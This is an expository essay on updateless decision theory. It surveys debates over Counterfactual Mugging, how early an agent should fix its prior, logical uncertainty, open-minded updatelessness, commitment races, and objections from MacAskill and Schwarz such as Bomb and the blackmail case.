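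### Whether an updateless agent ever needs to stay ignorant

Soto argued in 2024 that every agent faces a trade-off between learning and coordinating with its counterfactual selves, the versions of it that would exist in other branches. An agent that lets its choices depend on a fact it learns can act better in its own branch, but may then fail to do its part in a plan that spans several branches. Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on the information, the agent would just be updateless about it.

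Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this description of agents that refuse to learn. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to news as its past self would have wanted it to respond in that branch. News therefore never disrupts the agent's coordination with its other selves, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. He made an exception for cases where someone punishes the agent just for having the information.

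The two-bit example supports Yudkowsky. The UDT agent looks at both coins and does as well as any agent could, even if the host asks about the coin it has to ignore when dealing with Omega. Soto accepted the general point. He said that his talk of agents being scared of information was a simplification for lay readers, and that an updateless agent may well decide in advance to let an action depend on a later fact. The trade-off he had in mind is whether to allow that dependence, which the agent must settle before it knows how the fact will be useful. In a footnote to his original argument, he had granted that an agent could avoid the trade-off if it knew exactly which situations were coming. For example, an agent expecting a quiz question about a digit of pi could commit to working out the digit, answering, and then forgetting it.

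Yudkowsky's reply therefore assumes a good deal of foresight. The past self must have considered the situation, or there is nothing it would have wanted. Suppose the agent expects that some choice it can't yet describe will involve p. With probability x, the choice will resemble Omega's offer, and ignoring p will gain $4,950. Otherwise it will resemble the host's question, and ignoring p will lose $500. A blanket rule of ignoring p is then better if

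4,950x > 500(1 − x),

which holds if x is above about 9%. An agent that puts x at 5% will let its choices depend on p, while one that puts it at 20% won't. This is Soto's main point: no rule tells every agent which dependence to allow, whatever its beliefs. The past self can also be wrong about x, and an agent that never revises its prior has no way to correct the mistake.

The reply also assumes a lot of computing power, because there are far more policies than commitments. With three yes-or-no facts and one choice between two actions, there are 256 policies and 8 commitments. The agent must compare these policies before the facts influence its reasoning. When a fact is mathematical, this may be impossible, because the calculations needed to compare the policies could reveal it.

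### How early to fix the prior

An agent has in effect updated on whatever it knew when it fixed its prior, so an earlier prior sets aside more information. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) examines very early priors using an endless version of Omega's offer, in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would have paid on tails.

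Under the prior, each payment is worth $4,950, just like the first, so a UDT agent pays as long as Omega asks. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch in which it would have collected $1,000,000. Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay once would feel like fools by then.

He describes a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent follows UDT at each moment, using as its prior the beliefs it held at some earlier moment. That earlier moment also advances without limit. For example, an agent might always use its beliefs from ten weeks ago. If Omega tosses a coin only once, this agent pays for about ten weeks after seeing tails, then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its ten-week-old beliefs don't include the latest result. The agent is still dynamically inconsistent, because before the single toss it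 would want to bind itself to go on paying after the tenth week.

Soto favours a similar arrangement, in which a small, quick reasoner chooses policies for a more powerful one to follow. The small reasoner also learns, but much more slowly. If it thinks that paying Omega is right, the powerful one keeps paying until the small one changes its mind, which takes a long time.

Demski's main reason for letting the prior change is that an agent must start with a broad prior if it is to learn what its world is like. A broad prior includes many strange worlds, and an agent using UDT never stops counting them. He imagines a planet of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to update. Demski gives this planet a prior probability of one half, but a small probability is enough if the reward is big enough. If the probability is one in a thousand and the reward is $10 million, refusing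 Omega is worth $10,000 by the prior and paying is worth about $4,945, so the agent refuses. The arithmetic is the same as for No-mega, but Demski draws a conclusion about learning from it. Applying UDT to Omega's offer assumes that the agent has learned what problem it faces and that nothing else in its prior interferes, and a broad prior makes the second assumption unlikely.

Demski also raises the obvious objection that an agent that foresees the effects of Eventual Learning has an incentive to make itself fully updateless. UDT departs from what looks best in the agent's own branch only when the prior supplies a good reason, and Eventual Learning requires the agent to eventually ignore that reason. Demski answers that such a reason is only as good as the prior. The prior in a textbook problem is right by stipulation, but an agent's first guess about the world may be very poor. In 2024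 he added that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would not rewrite their own design. The following year, Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, so this part of his answer now depends on whether an agent with a broad prior meets the conditions of those results.

The same question arises for anyone designing an AI system to follow UDT. A system whose prior is too broad will make sacrifices for worlds its designers don't believe in, while one whose prior contains too much information will turn down bargains they would have endorsed. The designers' own prior would be a natural compromise, but people can't write their priors down. Suppose the designers have narrowed theirs to two candidates, and a system that averaged the two would do something disastrous by the standards of the correct one. Demski argues that they would want the system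 to find out which candidate is correct and drop the other. If so, the system should update about which prior is correct, even if it is updateless about coin flips.

His bargaining proposal is also a way of choosing a prior. If a policy can't be improved for one party without harming another, it has the highest expected value under some set of weights on the parties. *Geometric UDT* calls the weights produced by bargaining a fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which reflects the agent's beliefs. In the earlier example of an AI system with nosy values, honest weights of one half each favoured always making rainbows. If the weight on puppies rises to about 52.6%, all four of the system's policies are worth about 94.7, so making what humans value is no worse than the alternatives.

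The method fails if one party wants exactly the opposite of another. No change can benefit both, so the product of gains never rises above zero, and the rule gives the agent no reason to make changes that would help everyone else. Demski expects this to happen often with hypotheses from machine learning.

Bargaining can also limit how many times an agent pays. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski supposes that Omega will come five times over the same coin, that the agent starts with $500, and that the heads and tails parties maximise the product of their final wealth:

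| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This result assumes that each party would have $0 without an agreement. If they would instead keep their $500, any payment would leave the tails party worse off than no agreement, so the agent would never pay.

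### Logical coins

Omega can also use a logical coin, a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't yet worked out. Nesov introduced this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009). Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would pay on an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might give each parity a probability of one half, and being willing to pay then has an expected value of $4,950, as before.

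Unlike a coin flip, which could have landed heads, the 10,000th digit of pi couldn't have been odd, so the other branch is impossible. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the digit, because the axioms of arithmetic settle it and anyone certain of the axioms should be certain of the digit too.

Dai at first thought that an agent should update on its own calculations. In a 2009 discussion with Nesov, he considered an agent that can't compute the digit now but will be able to later, and argued that it should want its later self to refuse to pay if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega's simulation of the agent will also find that it is odd and will pay, so the agent wins the prize. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100.

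Nesov replied that Omega works out what the agent would do if the digit were even, rather than simulating what the agent would really calculate. He pictured this as surgery on the agent's program, in which Omega finds the step that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "false", and runs the rest. An agent that planned to pay only on finding an odd digit then refuses in the simulation and loses the prize.

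| What Omega simulates | Agent that always pays | Agent that pays only if it finds the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's real calculation | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| The agent with the result changed to "even" | $4,950 | $0 |

Dai's argument is correct for the first kind of Omega and wrong for the second. He then questioned whether the second kind is well defined. The question of what a program would do if told that the digit was even has an objective answer, because one can run the program on that input. But what it would do if the digit really were even depends on how Omega performs the surgery. Dai asked how Omega would handle a version in which 0 is odd. Nesov thought this change would be much harder to make, because so much of the agent's knowledge depends on 0 being even, but not different in kind.

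Dai also suggested a way to reach Nesov's answer without imagining that mathematics could have been different. When the agent's calculation returns "even", the digit may be even, or Omega may have altered the program. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as if it doesn't know the digit, and pay. Like the argument that the agent may be Omega's simulation, this works only if Omega predicts in a certain way.

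In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), cousin_it gives an argument for setting aside the results of calculations. An AI system that can't compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face Omega's offer. For the system, deciding whether the successor pays is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the system is willing to bet on digits of pi at all, it accepts, so it writes a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. To the successor, the digit's parity may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. A decision theory that never recommends replacing itself would apparently need a permanent prior over mathematical statements, and an agent following it would make sacrifices for worlds where arithmetic is false.

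The argument supports paying only when the digit was unknown at the time of writing. If Omega's coin were the claim that 2 + 2 = 4, the first system would already know the answer and write a successor that refuses to pay. An agent with a logical prior therefore has to decide how much mathematics the prior includes, as well as how much about the world. Extra computation before the prior is fixed changes which bargains the agent will honour.

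One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests keeping a fixed prior about physics while learning about logic. This would let an agent pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit the agent has calculated. But the agent would still write a successor that pays in the second case, which is the inconsistency cousin_it describes. Soto's worry also remains. An agent that expects an offer based on a digit of pi, and knows it would refuse after finding the digit even, has a reason not to calculate the digit, although knowing it might be useful for many other purposes.

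The choice of which information to set aside matters for ordinary bargaining too. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai considers parties who will combine their goals in one AI system. They could agree now on how much weight each goal gets, though these weights will probably look wrong once the parties know more mathematics. They could let the system calculate the weights later, or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Dai leaves open which is right.

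### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also fail by omitting a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that would have changed its original plan. Their example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve.

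Alice plays against a predictor that moves first, after foreseeing how she will respond. It dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare, and swerves if she would dare regardless. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. An updateful Alice swerves when she sees the predictor dare, because −1 is better than −10, so the predictor dares and she gets −1. An updateless Alice would dare even after seeing the predictor dare, so it swerves and she gets 0.

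Now suppose the predictor may instead be of a type that Macé and colleagues call crazy, which dares whatever Alice would do. If the prior probability of a crazy predictor is c, always daring is worth −10c and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so Alice should dare only if c is below one tenth.

The difficulty arises if the crazy type has never occurred to her. She adopts the policy of always daring, expecting the predictor to swerve, and thinks of the crazy type only after she sees the predictor dare. She can't handle this by ordinary updating, because her prior gave the new possibility no probability. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan and crashes. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the best policy under that prior.

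This is still a form of updatelessness, because Alice doesn't take account of the fact that the predictor has dared when she assesses her policies. The three kinds of agent respond to a daring predictor as follows:

| Agent | If c should have been 5% | If c should have been 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded | Dares | Swerves |
| Updateful | Swerves | Swerves |

In the middle row, when c is 5%, Alice can be sure that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen that she would dare and would have swerved. She dares anyway because, by her revised prior, the policy is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1. She is in the same position as someone who pays Omega after seeing tails.

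The answer then depends on what the revised prior should be, which Macé and colleagues leave open. Treating the two types of predictor as equally likely would set c at one half. Under another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, new possibilities should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. This doesn't help Alice, who had only one type of predictor in mind and so has no ratios to preserve. One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness later explained, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that an agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors. This would permit large changes without new evidence or new possibilities.

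A normal predictor can also exploit open-mindedness. Suppose Alice will set c at 20% once she thinks of the crazy type. Her best policy will then be to swerve, which is worth −1, while daring is worth −2. A normal predictor that foresees this can dare in order to bring the crazy type to her mind and make her swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent that would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, because an Alice who had known about both types from the start would also have chosen to swerve.

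A reader objected that Alice should simply have reserved some probability for opponents she hadn't thought of. The reply was that this could make her more cautious about committing, but wouldn't tell her what to do once she had a specific new opponent in mind. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that she may be overlooking something but not what, although it deals with experiments to find out how causes work, not commitments. It explains that reserving probability is hard because an agent could give weight to a missing hypothesis only if she already knew what it was.

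### When both players commit early

Alice does well against a normal predictor because the predictor learns about her policy before it moves. If each player wants the other to learn about its policy before moving, both have a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

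With Alice's payoffs, suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to daring, and that otherwise the other will give way to a commitment. Committing to dare has an expected payoff of −0.5, while letting the other dare gives −1, so both commit and each gets −10. Each driver chose correctly given their own prior. If they had thought longer, they might have realized that an opponent in the same position would reason the same way, but each feared that delay would let the other commit first.

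Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other, including what they learn by thinking, and this order can differ from the order in time. An agent that thinks about what its opponent is likely to do may find a reason to give way, and the opponent may predict that, so it can seem safer to commit before thinking any further. Becoming updateless makes many commitments at once, so agents racing to commit first are under pressure to become updateless while they still know very little.

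Even well-intentioned commitments carry this danger. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard of fairness. When they meet years later, each sees the other's idea of a fair demand as an attack, and they are locked into a war. He adds that he once resolved to be updateless from then on and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

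Open-minded updatelessness would let agents correct some of these early commitments, but Kokotajlo objected in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that the race would start again. If agents revise their priors whenever they notice a new kind of opponent, each can gain by committing to an outlandish strategy, letting the others notice it, and waiting for them to decide that they should have planned to give in. The authors replied that this only gives people an incentive to reveal possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about from the start. Kokotajlo found this no more comforting than ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats might also have planned to give in if they had foreseen them.

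Macé and colleagues show that an open-minded agent is no worse off than one that knew of every possibility from the beginning. But agents that know of every possibility can still race to commit, so open-mindedness fixes mistakes caused by a narrow prior without stopping the race. They also acknowledge that an open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded, for example because other agents can more easily simulate a fixed policy and will therefore take it more seriously.

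In the discussion of Soto's argument, one reader suggested designing agents so that others gain nothing by committing against them. In Chicken, such an agent would first try to agree on a fair outcome. If that failed, it would hold its opponent to slightly less than the opponent would have received under the agreement, even at the risk of a crash. An opponent that foresaw this would do better to cooperate. The scheme depends on both sides having compatible ideas of fairness, which Kokotajlo's warring systems lack. Soto doubts that advanced AI systems would all arrive at compatible priors, and thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

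## Whether rationality requires keeping the earlier plan

If Omega announces its offer early enough, CDT and EDT both recommend committing to pay, and UDT recommends paying without any commitment. The theories disagree about what the agent in Nesov's story should do, because it had no chance to commit and now knows that the coin landed tails. Its earlier self would have wanted it to pay, had anyone asked. Supporters and critics of paying disagree about whether the agent's mistake would be to keep the $100 or to hand it over.

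### Doing better on average

The simplest argument for paying is that payers end up richer. If a thousand payers meet a perfect Omega, about 500 of them receive $10,000 and the others lose $100, for a net gain of about $4.95 million. A thousand refusers get nothing. This is the same "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" argument that people who take one box use against CDT in Newcomb's problem.

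The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT, replied to the argument from riches that a good predictor who rewards irrational behaviour will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Those who take one box will say that an act which reliably brings a reward is the rational one. Gibbard and Harper also pointed to the version with transparent boxes, in which EDT agents take both boxes and end up as poor as CDT agents. The people who get rich in that version leave a visible $1,000 behind. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd, and objected that the argument from riches would justify it. Supporters of UDT think leaving the $1,000 is the right choice, so the case doesn't trouble them.

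Whether payers do better also depends on which people one compares. Among those whom Omega asks for money, every refuser ends up $100 ahead of every payer. The payers' higher average comes entirely from people whose coin landed heads. Schwarz makes the same point about other cases in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than selfish CDT agents. But he thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well it does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it, and by that test CDT usually wins. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

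How well a decision theory does on average also depends on the environment, since somebody might punish agents just for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim an advantage for it only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour alone. Omega's offer seems fair, because anyone who would pay gets the prize on heads, whatever their reason for paying. Schwarz replies that the two sides understand "depends" differently. A defender of causal decision theory will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

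Demski offered a more exact standard in a comment on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). By this standard, a theory does well if its policies have the highest expected utility according to the prior for the problem. MacAskill objected that the standard would have him eat the wrong sandwich. If he had expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, avocado would still be the better choice by his prior. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

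Under Demski's standard, the claim that payers do better is precise and true. But people who refuse to pay already accept that paying had the higher expected value before the toss. They would still need a reason to keep using that value after the coin has landed.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

One argument for keeping the earlier plan uses a case where an agent that ignores the other branch ends up with less money however the coin lands. Chris Leong and cousin_it independently proposed such a case, a symmetric version of Omega's offer now known as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid on the other result. An agent that would pay on either result gains $9,900, while one that would refuse on both gains nothing.

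Critics reply that EDT already recommends paying here. Let d be the amount by which the agent's paying now raises its probability that it would also have paid on the other side. Paying is then better than refusing by

$10,000 × d − $100,

which is positive if d exceeds one percentage point. The agent has little reason to expect its answers on heads and tails to differ, so d is probably close to 1. An EDT agent that has seen heads can therefore pay for the sake of money it will receive on heads. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, by contrast, Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality will change as a result of paying. An EDT agent can consistently pay in the symmetric case and refuse in the original one. A CDT agent refuses in both, because paying can't cause Omega to have made a different prediction.

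A defender of the case accepted this objection and suggested raising the price on tails to $200, so that an agent's willingness to pay $100 on heads would no longer guarantee that it would pay on tails. This makes little difference. On tails, d now has to exceed two percentage points, but with a $10,000 prize, the extra $100 is unlikely to make an agent that pays on heads refuse on tails.

Unequal prices can produce a case against EDT, but only if they are unequal enough to weaken the correlation between the agent's answers. Suppose Omega asks for $9,000 on tails, and the agent thinks that its answers to such different requests are only loosely related, so that d is 0.5. On tails, paying is then $4,000 worse than refusing, so an EDT agent refuses. If it can foresee this on heads, it will realise that paying $100 there can't win the prize, so it refuses on heads too and gets nothing either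 way. An agent that pays on either result gains $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails.

Leong later described a version with higher stakes in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks for $1. Once the agent has decided, Omega opens the envelope and, if it predicted a refusal, does $1 million worth of damage to the agent. Leong challenges the assumption that an agent should stop caring about possibilities once it has observed that they didn't happen. He quotes Scott Garrabrant, who believes that every known argument for maximising expected utility relies on this assumption.

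One reader said he would refuse, because the punishment depended on a counterpart who didn't exist. Another pointed out that the first reader had revealed what he would do if the coin had landed the other way, so Omega would predict a refusal and the real reader would suffer the damage. This is a good answer to the first reader, but the higher stakes make the case less useful against EDT, because an EDT agent now pays if d is more than one in a million. A third commenter asked why the new version should persuade defenders of CDT, who already know that they lose money to Omega.

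### Losses that a commitment would prevent

Defenders of CDT and EDT can also blame such losses on the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do this in *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding* (2004) with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth -10.

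Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. One piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so each is worth taking whatever she does with the rest. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

According to Arntzenius and his co-authors, Eve makes no error. They compare her to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking that piece, and together their recommendations get her expelled. On this view, Eve is worse off because she can't bind herself, but this inability isn't irrational.

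This defence relies on a general claim that Meacham calls the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Under this principle, an EDT agent's refusal to pay Omega wouldn't count against EDT, since the agent would have signed a contract to pay at any time before seeing tails. The principle wouldn't always protect CDT, because no agent can bind itself before a prediction made before it was born.

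Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind itself faces a different decision problem. He compares the principle to a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. In that case, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting for him there. As soon as the man decides on one city, CDT recommends the other. Some defenders reply that he could decide by tossing a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. But such a coin would raise his chance of survival from almost zero to 50%. Having it changes the decision problem, so CDT's advice to a man with the coin can't justify its advice to a man without one.

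Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But cohesive decision theory avoids these results without binding, so the principle is no defense of CDT or EDT.

This seems right about Satan's Apple, where everybody agrees that Eve ends up badly off. It settles less about Counterfactual Mugging, because the Binding Principle was supposed to excuse counterintuitive results, and people disagree about whether refusing to pay Omega is one. An agent that refuses after tails keeps its $100, and many people think it has done nothing odd.

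### One time at a time, or holding to a plan

The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a more general defence of refusing, known as time-slice rationality. He holds that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. A person's options at a given time are the decisions they can make then. Nobody can make today's decision and next week's at the same time, so a sequence of decisions isn't an option, and a person who decides well each time has met every requirement of rationality. Hedden also thinks a person's beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

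One argument that rationality does not require people to keep their earlier plans comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine makes two perfect copies of someone who planned to pay Omega, and destroys the original. If rationality required people to keep their own earlier plans, we would have to know whether either copy is the same person as the planner before we could say what it should do. Hedden thinks that what a person ought to do now depends on their present perspective, and that facts about identity should make no difference.

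On this view, the agent facing Omega can treat its earlier approval of paying as the opinion of someone who didn't know how the coin had landed. It has no more duty to follow that opinion than a stranger's. A supporter of time-slice rationality can still admit that the agent would have gained from a contract, just as two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma would.

Edward McClennen defends the opposite view, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out without needing the threat of a penalty, even if it would have chosen differently at the later decision without a plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can do this. Some concern when it is rational not to reconsider a decision. According to others, ways of deliberating should be judged by their results, so it is rational to act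 on a beneficial one even when it goes against one's present preferences.

Resolute choice gives the agent in Nesov's story no reason to pay, because that agent never made a plan. UDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory don't need one. After tails, the three approaches recommend the following:

| View | Agent with no earlier plan | Agent that planned to pay but is not bound |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, applied one time at a time | Refuse | Refuse |
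| Resolute choice | Refuse, since there is no plan to keep | Pay |
| UDT and cohesive decision theory | Pay | Pay |

A supporter of UDT therefore has to argue that an agent must keep both the plans it made and the plans it would have made but didn't.

### Bomb

MacAskill tests this demand with a case where keeping the plan is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulated agent chose Right. It erred in only one in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and no predictor will ever affect its life again.

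CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT and UDT recommend taking Left, and we can see why by comparing the two policies in advance. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, their expected costs are:

- take Right on seeing a bomb: $100
- take Left on seeing a bomb: D / 10²⁴

Taking Left is the better policy unless D exceeds 10²⁶ dollars. An agent with this policy will almost certainly find Left empty and take it for free. People accept far greater risks of death to save less than $100, for example when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. If the predictor were wrong once in a million cases, the limit on D would fall to $100 million, and many people would prefer the policy of taking Right.

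MacAskill thinks the recommendation to take Left refutes FDT because it violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and replies that a version of the principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

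Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Omega. After tails, the agent knows that paying will leave it $100 poorer and that refusing will cost nothing. Supporters of UDT reject the principle for that reason, so it isn't a premise both sides accept. Bomb makes the principle much harder to reject, because the UDT agent gives up its life instead of $100 for the sake of branches it knows didn't happen.

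Demski replied that a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's construction. In Bomb, the description includes the story of the predictor and its error rate, so he thinks we should judge agents by how they do across all the outcomes possible in the story. Out of a trillion trillion agents whose policy is to take Left, only about one would see a bomb. Agents whose policy is to take Right almost always see one, and pay $100.

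Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left, and the predictor will leave the real box empty. What the agent would do on seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction. A real agent that sees one should conclude that the predictor made a mistake and, even under UDT, should take Right. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too. But an agent that knew this might wonder whether it was the simulation. If it was, taking Left would save the real agent $100 and hurt nobody. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if the agent is certain it is real.

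Several of MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's account of prediction. If a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, it isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. The two calculators compute the same thing only if the sign means "positive" in that country. Updateless EDT avoids these difficulties because it depends only on whether the agent's policy is evidence about the prediction, but it still recommends taking Left in Bomb.

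### Schwarz's blackmail and procreation cases

Schwarz objects to updateless advice even when the stakes are ordinary. Suppose someone can escape ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from premises the other side accepts.

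In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he values existing even in misery. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz observes that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

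A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent, since each father must have made himself miserable for the same reason as his son, back through endless generations. Schwarz answered that the father's choice need only be probable evidence about the son's. A better reply is that the man's values favour the policy, because by his prior he might not have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. But this relies on the updateless standard that Schwarz rejects. It also requires the man to make himself miserable for the sake of existing when he already exists.

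Schwarz accepts that people who resist blackmail or cooperate with others often do well, but he explains this by what they want rather than by FDT. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride may prefer ruin to giving in, so blackmailers will leave it alone. An agent that cares about its twin will cooperate with it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One can therefore get many of the benefits of FDT by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent that hated turning Omega down would also pay after tails, but it would be satisfying a desire that the agent in Nesov's story doesn't have. Schwarz sees little need to design agents for predictors like Omega, because in a world like ours people almost never meet them.

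### Whether both sides can be right

MacAskill suggests that the two sides may be judging different things. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better to follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts, and thinks most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims concern the best decision procedure.

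He proposes Global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might assess. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though it is right to be the kind of person who cooperates. Similarly, one could say that refusing is the right act after tails and that being a payer is the right disposition. The first judgement reflects the −$100 from paying after tails, and the second reflects the $4,950 expected value, before the toss, of being a payer.

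This explains how both sums can be correct, but not when to judge the disposition. As with the contract, CDT favours becoming a payer only before Omega's scan, so by the time Omega asks for money, Global CDT recommends neither paying nor becoming the kind of agent that pays. Global CDT supports being a payer only if one judges the disposition from an earlier point, and its supporters would have to explain why that point matters for dispositions and not for acts.

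Demski rejects the idea that the two sides are merely answering different questions. He distinguishes three ways of thinking about decision theory. An adviser tells someone with given beliefs and options what to do. A designer chooses a procedure for turning beliefs and options into actions, then sees how it fares in a situation. A naturalist tries to explain the agency we observe in the world. The adviser considers Omega's offer only from the point after the coin lands tails, while the designer also considers heads, when Omega runs the same procedure to find out what it would do on tails.

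Demski thinks the designer's definition of a decision problem is better because it shows when a decision procedure is incompatible with the problem as described. In the smoking lesion problem, if everyone follows CDT and prefers smoking, everyone smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. A CDT agent who believes the statistics and applies them to itself has false beliefs. Demski considers it unfair to judge a procedure by how it acts on a false description of its situation.

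He therefore asks that a problem be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs it gives an agent match the true frequencies. He describes two ways to make this exact:

- *Observation calibration.* The agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities conditional on the observation it is responding to. Omega may present this observation to the agent hypothetically, even if it didn't occur.
- *Subjective-state calibration.* The beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions on which the agent has them, including occasions when Omega is only consulting the procedure to make a prediction.

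Counterfactual Mugging satisfies the first condition. When the agent answers, it assigns tails a probability of 1, which is the correct probability conditional on tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs the procedure hypothetically with the same belief. Averaged over both coin outcomes, a procedure that pays gains $4,950 and one that refuses gains nothing. UDT gives the best procedure for any problem calibrated in this way.

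The second condition excludes Nesov's version of the story. If the coin lands heads, Omega consults the agent's decision procedure about what it would do on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks the real agent for money. An agent that is certain of tails in both cases is therefore wrong half the time. To satisfy the condition, the agent must know that it might be part of Omega's prediction. It then assigns tails a probability of one half, and can pay Omega for the same reason that an updating agent would if it might be a simulation. The second condition therefore favours theories that update, because it removes the cases in which updating does badly.

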